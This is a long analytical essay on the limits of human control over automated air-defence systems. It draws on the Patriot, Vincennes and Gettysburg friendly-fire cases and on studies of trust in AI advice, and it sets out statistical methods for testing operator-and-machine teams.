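The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, and that this was no surprise because it had also done badly in many training exercises. The exercises had exposed the problem, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

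Patriot's design also suited the war poorly. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of fighting, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

When friendly sorties outnumber enemy missiles by 41,000 to nine, even very good software produces a large share of false alarms. Suppose it mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would then report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols on the screen would be friendly aircraft. At one mistake in 1,000, there would be 41 false missiles, more than four-fifths of the total. (These error rates are invented, as the true ones are not public.) A crew trained mostly on scenarios with real attacks will learn to expect that a missile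 symbol means a missile, even though nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

The board recommended changes to the software, displays and training that would give operators more oversight and control.

### Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

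Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. The data Aegis recorded were largely correct and showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a code of the kind civil aircraft use. Yet crew in the combat information centre told the captain that the airliner was descending towards them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) attributed much of this error to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting data to fit the attack they expected.

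Some of the checks went wrong for ordinary reasons. An officer had a sailor look up the airliner in the published flight schedule, but the sailor didn't find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to poor light, a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. Around the time the captain heard about an F-14, one of the ship's guns jammed. He ordered a hard turn to bring the other gun to bear, and the ship heeled so far that loose objects flew around the room.

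Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight and never received it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. In effect, the aircraft counted as hostile until somebody proved otherwise. The eight-second clock on the base's gun has the same default.

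The Vincennes incident is poor evidence for automation bias because people, not the software, labeled the airliner an F-14. The crew would have done better to trust the altitude on their own screens.

### Gettysburg in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the American ships that night, and Gettysburg's crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

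The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation as saying that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had frequent faults, including stale data. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also degraded. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes investigators as saying that the people on watch had an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked.

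The watch on Gettysburg was also changing over, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. Some of the crew believed all friendly aircraft had returned to the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg had taken no part in planning that night's strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. A joint training voyage had lasted only two of its planned ten days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships.

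The Aviationist also writes that "no mechanical failures contributed to the event". This seems to conflict with the IFF malfunction that the same article describes, and with the $55 million that the Navy has since spent correcting faults in Aegis. A naval officer told reporters that the IFF problem had occurred across the fleet.

Even so, the investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and concluded that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The group lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates and colleagues speaking up firmly when a decision looks wrong. The battle watch captain, an officer coordinating the fight, took no step to halt fire until almost five minutes after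 the first report of the shooting, which included a radio call of "Stop shooting at us".

In this attack, automation failed by supplying bad information, and nobody warned the people relying on it. The published findings contain no claim that software recommended the attack or that anyone deferred to such a recommendation.

### Similar accidents, different failures

In each of these cases, a crew mistook a friendly or civilian aircraft for a threat and fired at it. The crews lost control in different ways, so the remedies differ a good deal.

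An error counts as **automation bias** only if the machine's output was wrong and the operator had evidence against it that they could have used. None of the public findings clearly shows both. The Tornado case comes closest because the army had taught its crews to trust the system, but they had little evidence that it was wrong.

**Lost awareness of the situation** is much better supported. It happens when people's picture of who is where, and of which equipment works, no longer matches reality. An operator in this state may follow every rule and still fire at the wrong target. Gettysburg's crew believed that the friendly jets had landed and that the IFF was working. The Patriot crew knew their picture was poor but did not know that a Tornado was in front of them.

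**Too little time** is a separate failure only if more time would have helped. It probably would have helped in the Tornado case, because the computer was likely to reclassify the aircraft as its path changed. The Gettysburg investigators said there was enough time. The captain of the Vincennes had a few minutes, but he was fighting gunboats at the same time, so he had less than that to consider the airliner.

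**Misunderstood operating modes** are settings that make a machine do something its operator does not expect. The Vincennes inquiry thought it likely that one operator had left his IFF equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had flown on. He probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there and attributed its code to the airliner. A misunderstood mode may also have led to Lieutenant White's death. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes a commander who ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without realising that the system was set to fire automatically as soon as they were. This account is plausible, but the published summary of the inquiry into White's death has too little detail to confirm it.

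These failures make each other worse. An operator with only eight seconds has no time to discover that a display is out of date, and without knowing this, has little reason to doubt it.

### The moral crumple zone

The last failure is in how blame is assigned after the shooting. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

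The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in the position she describes, but the official inquiries did not blame the crew. The British board listed the classification criteria, the training, the missing codes and the routing of aircraft among the causes. Lieutenant White's father said of the soldiers who killed his son, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

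The Vincennes case fits somewhat better. *No Navy comment on Vincennes report* (The Press, 1988) relayed a newspaper report, published before the Navy released its findings, that one officer had drawn most of the blame and that the cause was human error rather than any major fault in Aegis. Both claims could be true, but neither addresses the design of the displays. Crowe's endorsement of the inquiry recommended improving how Aegis presented information to people, which suggests that the system played some part in the accident. The Pentagon eventually withdrew an administrative censure.

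The captain of the Gettysburg had real authority, and the investigators thought he had the means to understand the equipment problems and reduce them, so a defender of the Navy can fairly say he was not a crumple zone. He lost his command about a month after the shot. But he had not planned the strikes, shortened the training voyage or written the faulty software. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the carrier group. The captain may deserve some, but not all, of the blame for the shot.

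Elish's idea is more useful as a question for accident investigators to ask than as a prediction of what they will find. Investigators can only guess whether another competent person would have done better, but testers can put twenty competent people in the same situation.

### Experiments on trust in advice

Experimenters can also do something that no accident allows, which is to give people wrong advice on purpose and see who accepts it.

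In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, with AI industries of different sizes, decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The researchers varied whether advice came from a human analyst or an AI system and how competent the adviser was said to be, then measured whether participants changed their first answer.

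People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, people's self-confidence and how the adviser was described also made a difference.

If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make operators worse by taking them from suspicion to overconfidence. That is far from certain, because the participants were members of the public, nobody's life was at stake, and no crew was talking to them. Horowitz and Kahn also couldn't randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, as they did the advice, so people who know more about AI may differ in other ways that explain part of the curve.

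In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one of the images again without its marker. Participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to kill with a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their decision. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information about whether the participant was right.

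When the robot disagreed with them, participants usually reversed their decision, and in the online experiment they did so about two-thirds of the time. If someone who is right 70 per cent of the time unaided gave way to two out of three random disagreements, they would be right only about 43 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The researchers also varied the robot. Whether it was physically in the room or on a screen made no difference, and people trusted a more humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. The large effect was that people deferred to all the robots.

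The participants were not necessarily reckless. They had seen the images only briefly, were unsure of their memory and could not check the images again, and a second opinion is usually useful. The experiment shows that a human approval step can add very little when the human is unsure and has no independent source of information, as was the case for the Patriot crew.

Neither experiment used trained air-defence crews. Crews that have practised on false alarms should resist bad advice better than students do, but crews that the army has drilled to trust the system may resist it less. The natural next experiment would train serving crews on two different courses, one with false alarms and one without, and then give them the same wrong proposals.

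### Whether control has become nominal

The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, take a much darker view of air defence as a whole. They surveyed 28 air-defence systems and several accidents, including the Patriot and Vincennes shootings. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To control an attack, an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, to understand the situation outside, and to have the time and ability to question a particular proposal.
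2. Over several decades, armed forces have automated more and more of the work of finding, identifying and engaging targets.
3. This has left operators supervising a process that is too fast and too complex for them to question, so the conditions in step 1 often fail.
4. Armed forces have meanwhile come to treat this arrangement as normal and acceptable.
5. So a human is still present, but the control that the human exercises is often nominal, and existing practice is a bad model for rules on newer weapons.

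This directly challenges Horowitz and Scharre, who took existing defensive systems as examples of weapons under human control. Step 4 is perhaps the most important part because, if governments agree that air defences already have acceptable human control, any new weapon can meet the standard by giving its operator as little to do as air defence operators have.

Defenders of automation point out that incoming missiles may leave no time for discussion and that crews make mistakes machines would not. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. On Vincennes, the crew got the altitude wrong even though it was recorded correctly. On Gettysburg, the crew had time to think and fired anyway. More human control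 would not obviously have saved anyone in either case.

That reply refutes the idea that more human involvement is always safer, but it is weaker against Bode and Watts's own claim. Patriot's automation was designed to shoot down missiles, but it had trouble telling them apart from friendly aircraft, which is a different skill. The board that praised the missile defence also wanted operators to have more control. And correct altitude data in a machine's memory doesn't help a crew if the display leaves them believing the opposite.

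Step 3 is the weak point in Bode and Watts's case, because accidents are a biased sample. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003, and the units shot down two. In some of the other encounters, operators may have refused a wrong target suggested by the software. If they did so fifty times, they had real control that failed twice, but if they never did, the software was sorting friend from foe while they more or less just watched. The public inquiries don't report how often operators refused wrong targets, so they cannot settle whether control was nominal.

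Armed forces could collect this data if they logged every wrong proposal, whether or not the operator rejected it, in exercises as well as in combat.

### What a test has to reproduce

A demonstration in which a rested operator correctly vetoes firing on one obvious helicopter would not have revealed any of the failures above. Each failure has to be tested under its own conditions, which the table applies to the base's gun.

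| Failure | Conditions to reproduce | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A long run of correct proposals, then a wrong one, with contrary evidence available from a source outside the gun's software | The operator has the contrary evidence and lets the gun fire |
| Lost awareness | A change of shift, a late change to the flight schedule, and an IFF or data link that fails without warning | The crew is confident about who is flying, and wrong |
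| Too little time | The real eight-second clock, several proposals at once, and another urgent job to do | The operator reaches the right decision after the first round has left |
| Misunderstood modes | A restart, a handover or a change of alert status partway through | The gun does something that the operator has just said it would not do |
| Moral crumple zone | The same hard case given to many well-trained, rested crews | Most of them fail, which points to the design rather than the individual |

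Testers can easily forget the contrary evidence in the first row. If they inject a false target and give the operator nothing to check it against, a failure to veto shows only that the operator lacked information. By running the case twice, once with a radio call from the helicopter and once without, testers can distinguish a crew that trusts the gun too much from a crew that the base did not inform.

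The mix of traffic in a test also affects what operators learn to expect. Testers usually have a reason to favour hostile drones, since each one produces a result and a quiet hour produces none. But an operator who faces nine drones and one helicopter in a morning learns that almost everything is a drone. The Patriot crews worked with roughly the opposite ratio. Testers can get closer to that ratio with an unloaded gun, recorded traffic and a few long, boring shifts, although operators who know they are being tested will probably stay more alert than usual.

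Finally, test teams should leave some faults unrepaired during trials. Range staff will want the IFF working, the codes loaded and the radio links up before an expensive trial begins, partly because broken equipment can cause accidents. But a trial with everything working would have left out the missing codes and silent transponder that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, and the stale IFF data that misled Gettysburg's crew. Test teams should give priority to reproducing faults that were found in earlier exercises and have not yet been fixed.

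## Measuring the human and the machine together

A base could test its gun's software on recorded drone flights and its operators on a classroom simulator, and get a low error rate for each. Those two rates would not show how often the gun, with an operator watching, fires at the wrong thing. The operator's judgement matters most when the software is wrong, and the conditions that mislead the software, such as a low sun, may also mislead the operator.

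### The error rate of a team

When a machine proposes targets and a person can refuse them, testers can calculate the rate of wrong engagements like this:

wrong-engagement rate = P(wrong recommendation) × P(operator accepts | recommendation is wrong)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. On the base's gun, an operator who does nothing for eight seconds is counted as accepting the recommendation.

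Suppose 2 per cent of the gun's proposals are wrong, and operators tested by the base in a quiet laboratory miss 10 per cent of the wrong proposals they are shown. The rate of wrong engagements is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or two in every thousand proposals.

That estimate holds only if the errors staged in the laboratory resemble the gun's own. The laboratory staff may well have chosen mistakes that were easy to stage, such as proposing a goose as a target at midday. But the gun's own mistakes might cluster at dusk, when glare spoils the camera picture that the operator also has to rely on. If operators accept 60 per cent of those mistaken proposals, the rate of wrong engagements is 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or twelve per thousand. That is six times the estimate, with the same software and operators.

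The human and the machine can also catch each other's mistakes. Image-recognition software sometimes makes mistakes that hardly any person would. If operators accepted only 1 per cent of the wrong proposals, the combined error rate would fall to 0.02 per cent. The base can't find out which of these situations it is in by testing the operators and the software separately.

Operators also adapt to the machine. If an update cuts the share of the gun's proposals that are wrong from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, operators will hardly ever see a mistake and may check less carefully. If they then accept 60 per cent of the wrong proposals instead of 10 per cent, the wrong-engagement rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, even though a test of the software alone would show a fourfold improvement.

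The formula leaves out hostile drones that the software never proposes and those that the operator vetoes by mistake. Both kinds reach the base, so testers have to count them separately.

### Running a team test

A team test of the gun needs the real display, the real eight-second clock and a gun that cannot fire. Testers would start by drawing crews from the soldiers who will work the gun, including new arrivals and the night shift. Volunteers are a poor substitute because they are likely to be keener on the technology than their colleagues.

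The crews then take only the course that the army plans to give everyone. They need enough practice with the display that testers do not mistake early fumbling for bad judgement. If the testers add a special lesson on false alarms, they will be measuring crews trained differently from those the army will have.

Next, the testers insert known machine errors. The best source is the gun's own record of proposals that turned out to be wrong, replayed with the original radar and camera data, because that data still contains whatever misled the software. Testers can invent errors more easily, but operators may find those easier to spot.

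*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* gave members of the public deliberately varied advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) extends this approach to soldiers in training, comparing people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. They answered before and after receiving advice, which the researchers made accurate in some cases and inaccurate in others. The researchers also varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI system, and how much testing and training the adviser had supposedly had.

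Asking people twice, before and after they see the advice, separates those who were already wrong from those the advice misled. The gun's operators have no time to answer twice, but testers can show the same picture to some crews with the software's "hostile" label and to others without it. If 90 per cent of the crews without the label recognise a helicopter and only 40 per cent of the crews with it do, the label is causing most of the misses among the crews who see it.

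The testers should also vary the workload and the communications. Crews might face one proposal or four, with the radio working or dead, which makes four combinations. Each crew should face these in a different order, because otherwise practice will raise the scores for whichever condition comes last.

For every proposal, the log should record the software version, when the proposal appeared, when the operator looked at it, what the crew said, when anyone pressed the button and when the gun would have fired.

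In the debrief, before revealing which proposals were wrong, testers replay the hard cases and ask the crew what they believed at the time. The log entry is the same whether an operator never doubted the proposal or doubted it but ran out of time. Memory is unreliable once people know how things turned out, so testers can use the debrief to help explain the log but not to correct it.

### What each measure misses

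The share of wrong advice that operators accept is the most direct measure, since it is the second term in the formula. It does not show why they accepted it, because overtrust, missing information and lack of time can all produce the same figure.

Testers also need to measure the share of correct advice that operators reject. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A rejection rate does not show how much harm each rejection does, because a drone that an operator wrongly refuses to engage may be carrying a camera or a bomb.

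Tests have to compare the time operators need with the time they have. Suppose the gun takes one second to cancel a shot, leaving seven of the eight seconds, and an operator needs three seconds to check a proposal. If four proposals appear together, the operator can check only two before time runs out on all of them. Averages hide this kind of problem. If decisions take five seconds on average but one in ten takes nine, the operator is too late in a tenth of cases. Timing data also have a gap specific to veto systems, because operators press nothing when they accept a proposal. The log is therefore the same whether an operator checked and agreed or was not looking at the display. Eye-tracking equipment helps, but it cannot establish whether an operator who looked at a symbol also thought about it.

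Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, describes its use with Air Force personnel who ran simulated ground-robot missions under cyber-attack. Ratings given at the end of a session do not separate two frantic minutes from fifty dull ones. Worse, an operator who has stopped checking the gun's proposals will honestly report a light workload.

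*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment in which a software agent recommended actions to people supervising several drones. The operators followed most of its recommendations, and on average they believed they could manage 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.039), which looks only for an improvement, but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value and miss the usual 0.05 threshold. More importantly, these figures measure the operators' confidence, which can be far from their performance. Operators could feel able to handle more drones because the agent helped, or because they had stopped questioning its advice. They also completed the four scenarios in a fixed order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results.

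Testers can measure a crew's awareness of the situation by freezing the exercise and blanking the screen. They might then ask where the medical helicopter is, whether the identification system is working and what the gun will do in the next ten seconds if nobody acts. These questions cover what the crew has perceived, what it understands and what it expects. The drawback is that operators learn from the questions what to watch, so after the second freeze they will pay more attention to the helicopter.

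Recovery after failure is the measure testers can most easily forget, because they have to break something halfway through a run to test it. They cut the link to the operator's screen, time how long the crew takes to notice and to regain control, and record what the gun would have shot in the meantime. The result covers only the failures the testers thought of, and crews that have been through one failure will notice the next one sooner.

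### Good judgement or a quick finger

The rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice should be considered together. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists adopted from early work on radar, combines them to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer over the other.

For the gun, let H be the share of wrong proposals that an operator vetoes and F the share of correct proposals that the same operator vetoes. The theory assumes that the evidence for a veto varies from case to case along a bell curve, with one curve for correct proposals and another, of equal width, for wrong ones. The function z turns a proportion into a distance along such a curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Then:

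- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- readiness to veto: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the operator distinguishes wrong proposals from correct ones more reliably. A c of zero means no bias, a positive c means reluctance to veto, and a negative c means eagerness to veto. The table shows three invented operators, each reviewing 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong.

| Operator | Wrong proposals vetoed | Correct proposals vetoed | d′ | c | Wrong engagements | Hostile drones let go |
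|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 2 | 98 |
| Blake | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 2 | 490 |
| Casey | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 | 8 | about 10 |

Avery and Blake would score the same on a test consisting only of planted errors, even though Blake vetoes half of the real drones. Blake needs better information or more practice at recognising aircraft. Casey tells drones from helicopters as well as Avery does but hesitates to intervene, so another recognition course probably would not help. A commander might help Casey more by making clear that nobody gets into trouble for a mistaken veto.

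Most of Avery's vetoes are mistakes. Avery stops 18 wrong proposals and 98 right ones, because there are so many more right ones. A commander who saw only that Avery's vetoes were usually wrong might tell Avery to stop vetoing, which would make the gun more dangerous.

Whether Avery or Casey is the better operator for the base depends on how much harm a drone can do to the base compared with the harm the gun can do to a helicopter. People have to make that judgment because the theory doesn't cover it. The theory's estimates are also unreliable when there are few trials. If an operator vetoes every planted error, z(H) is infinite, and testers have to apply a correction or run more cases.

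### Gaps in the Pentagon's methods

In its 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense describes its models and measures for human-machine teams as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Current methods rely on "single-use test cases" that do not treat people and machines as partners or establish how to measure the team's effectiveness. The traditional measures, reaction time and accuracy, may not be enough. Test equipment often gives a poor view of what the autonomous system is doing and what it will do next, which makes it hard to tell whether a person or the software caused a failure.

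The guidebook also warns that evaluating a team takes more than questionnaires about users' opinions. This is sensible because the operators most at risk of missing an error are often satisfied with the machine. Evaluators can still use questionnaires to learn that a display is confusing or a shift too long, but they should not rely on them to show that an operator can control a weapon.

For systems with a human on the loop, the department advises testing whether the system can detect an anomaly and alert the person, and whether the person can respond effectively. The base could point the camera at a setting sun and see whether the software warns the operator that the picture is unreliable. If it doesn't, measuring the operator's response to alerts will be of little use.

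The department recommends measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue, but concedes that its methods assume fairly predictable people and stable machines. Those assumptions "may not hold true in dynamic or stress-intensive environments", a serious limitation for a guidebook on weapons. Validating the measures of awareness and trust would also take a lot of money and specialist staff.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

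In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which military personnel and AI tools worked on simulated battles. Each lasted about two weeks in Las Vegas, where software teams wrote or adapted their tools during the experiment. The tools recommended actions and could not fire anything, so they fall outside the guidebook's scope. The experiments still address the same problem of how people perform with a machine's advice.

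In the first, in April 2025, American and Canadian personnel worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the service's initial findings that, with AI, the staff made decisions seven times faster, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said the machines' errors were comparable to human errors. Because the staff used AI second, some of the gain may have come from practice. Giving half the crews the AI first would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the AI.

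The second experiment, in July, tested tools for choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one military team built them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), developers first watched crews work unaided, and the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. That is the right comparison for a team test, but DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, whose reporter watched part of the event, says the companies' staff often sat beside the operators during practice runs. Operators at war won't have a tool's programmer beside them when it makes a strange recommendation.

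Officials gave very different figures for the speed. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the July experiment, said that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff needed 16 minutes for three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference from Claude's figures. This larger figure counts plans per second, but a commander can use only a limited number of plans. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Only about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, though a fix would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 out of 300 options would be faulty. The tools ranked their options, so operators did not have to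 read them all, but a ranking helps only if it puts the faulty options near the bottom.

Ohlund described the software's error rate as comparable to the human one. Claude was more cautious, saying that not all of the plans were viable and that the faults were subtle. The War Zone quotes his example of a plan that uses a weapon reliant on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A tool that matches the human error rate can still be unsafe, because people have to spot its errors as well as avoid their own. The published results do not include how often operators chose a faulty recommendation, so anyone trying to apply the formula has only its first term.

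*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the official account of the third experiment, held in September, describes seven software teams working with American, Canadian and British operators. It does not give the number of operators. The task was to draw up courses of action, such as moving aircraft to another base after an attack. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

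The comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best tool against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The developers of the best tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and converted all the text into a form it could process. Organisers also supplied the weather by hand, as announcements of closed airfields or delays, which may have prevented the kind of weather mistake the tools made in the July experiment.

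The Air Force wants the technology, and it both ran the experiment and judged the plans. A stronger experiment would have outside officers score the plans without knowing which came from people. Still, a gap between 48 and 97 per cent is hard to dismiss entirely and suggests that well-prepared software can help overloaded staff with unfamiliar problems.

The headline result compares the machine with humans, though, and is little evidence of how well the two work together. A lieutenant who took part called some outputs "80% solutions" and said working with them increased her trust. Whether her trust was well placed depends on what she would have done with the other 20 per cent. The organisers could test this by slipping a few faulty plans into the best tool's output and recording who approved them.

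Such data may exist, since the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected figures on performance, workload and teamwork in the second experiment, though the official account reports no workload scores. After another event in the series in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but that early trends again showed much faster decisions. Researchers collected workload data at a further event in July, and ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes the Air Force Research Laboratory's lead as saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. Operators with more attention to spare should catch more errors, but only if they use it to check for them.

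### Do explanations help?

People often propose having the software give reasons for its recommendations, to help operators check them. In the July experiment the tools often did so, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident, but more confidence is an improvement only when the recommendation is right.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran a controlled study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), in which participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score, while others also saw an explanation. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but the explanations did not increase that gain. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

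In signal detection terms, the explanations made people more willing to agree but no better at telling good advice from bad. The participants were members of the public doing harmless tasks, so the result may not carry over to air defence. It does show that explanations can make people more compliant, so testers shouldn't count an explanation as a safeguard until they have tested its effect when the machine's proposal is wrong.

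For the gun, testers could compare three displays. The first shows only the word "hostile". The second adds the software's reasons, such as that the object is slow and has not answered the identification signal. The third adds information the software did not use, such as the helicopter schedule. The software's reasons might well persuade an operator to accept the "hostile" label for a helicopter whose transponder has failed, because they are true even though they support the wrong conclusion. The schedule gives the operator independent grounds for a veto. An explanation that takes five seconds to read, however, uses most of the eight seconds available.

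### When operators know it is a test

Soldiers who know that testers have planted errors will look for them. Signal detection theory gives a sense of how much this could matter. If an operator wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes, the best setting for readiness to veto is

c = ln(β) / d′

where β is the ratio of correct to wrong proposals, multiplied by the cost of vetoing a hostile drone and divided by the cost of engaging something friendly.

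Avery has a d′ of 2.56, and we assume for now that the two mistakes are equally serious. In a test where half of the proposals are wrong, β is 1, the best c is 0, and Avery catches 90 per cent of the errors. On duty, where 2 per cent are wrong, β is 49 and the best c is 1.52. Avery would now catch only about 41 per cent of the errors and accept the other 59 per cent, close to the 60 per cent in the earlier example. The change comes from Avery adjusting to rarer errors, not from becoming tired, careless or worse at recognising helicopters.

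Shooting down a helicopter is worse than missing one drone, and if the base treats it as 49 times worse, β returns to 1 and Avery's figure returns to 90 per cent. But that requires operators to keep a rare disaster in mind through weeks of correct proposals, which people find difficult. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did.

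The obvious remedy is to plant errors about as rarely as the gun makes them, but crews must then review a great many proposals before testers learn much. Testers can reduce that number by planting errors at two or three rates and measuring how quickly the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. Some sessions should contain no planted errors, so that crews can't assume one is coming.

Testers can also hide the timing of the false proposals without deceiving crews about the test. The base tells its crews that false proposals will appear sometime in the next three months, then inserts them into ordinary shifts on a training display. Airport security does the same kind of thing when it adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images that screeners check. Vigilance will be high in the first week and should then drift towards its usual level. Crews also talk to each other, so testers need a new set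 of errors for each crew.

There is no comparable remedy for participants' knowledge that nobody can die in a test. It isn't clear whether this knowledge makes operators veto more proposals or fewer. An operator might veto freely because no drone will hit the barracks, or let doubtful proposals run because no helicopter will crash. The pilot who switched off his AI assistant in a real aircraft might have left it on in a simulator. Testers can add stress with noise, fatigue, time pressure and a commander demanding answers, as they did in the September experiment, but these don't reproduce fear or responsibility for a death.

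Once the gun is in use, testers can at least measure how much operators' behaviour differs from the trials. If operators veto 12 per cent of proposals in trials but 2 per cent on duty, with a similar mix of traffic, their behaviour has changed and the base should stop relying on the catch rate from the trials.

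## What a limited number of trials can show

Suppose the base unloads its gun and flies a friendly helicopter towards it 600 times, with a trained crew at the screen, and the gun never reaches the point of firing. The failure rate in those trials is zero, but this doesn't show that the gun and its crews will never shoot down a helicopter. The base can still work out how high the true failure rate could be before 600 trials without a failure would be very unlikely.

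### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a trial fails, meaning that the gun would have fired on the helicopter. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in another, each succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, only about one in 400 sets of 600 trials would have no failures, so the base can reasonably rule that rate out. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, 55 per cent of such sets would have none.

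To turn this into a rule, testers choose a small probability α, usually 5 per cent, and find the failure rate at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

The base needs 2,995 independent trials without a failure to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This number is n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up.

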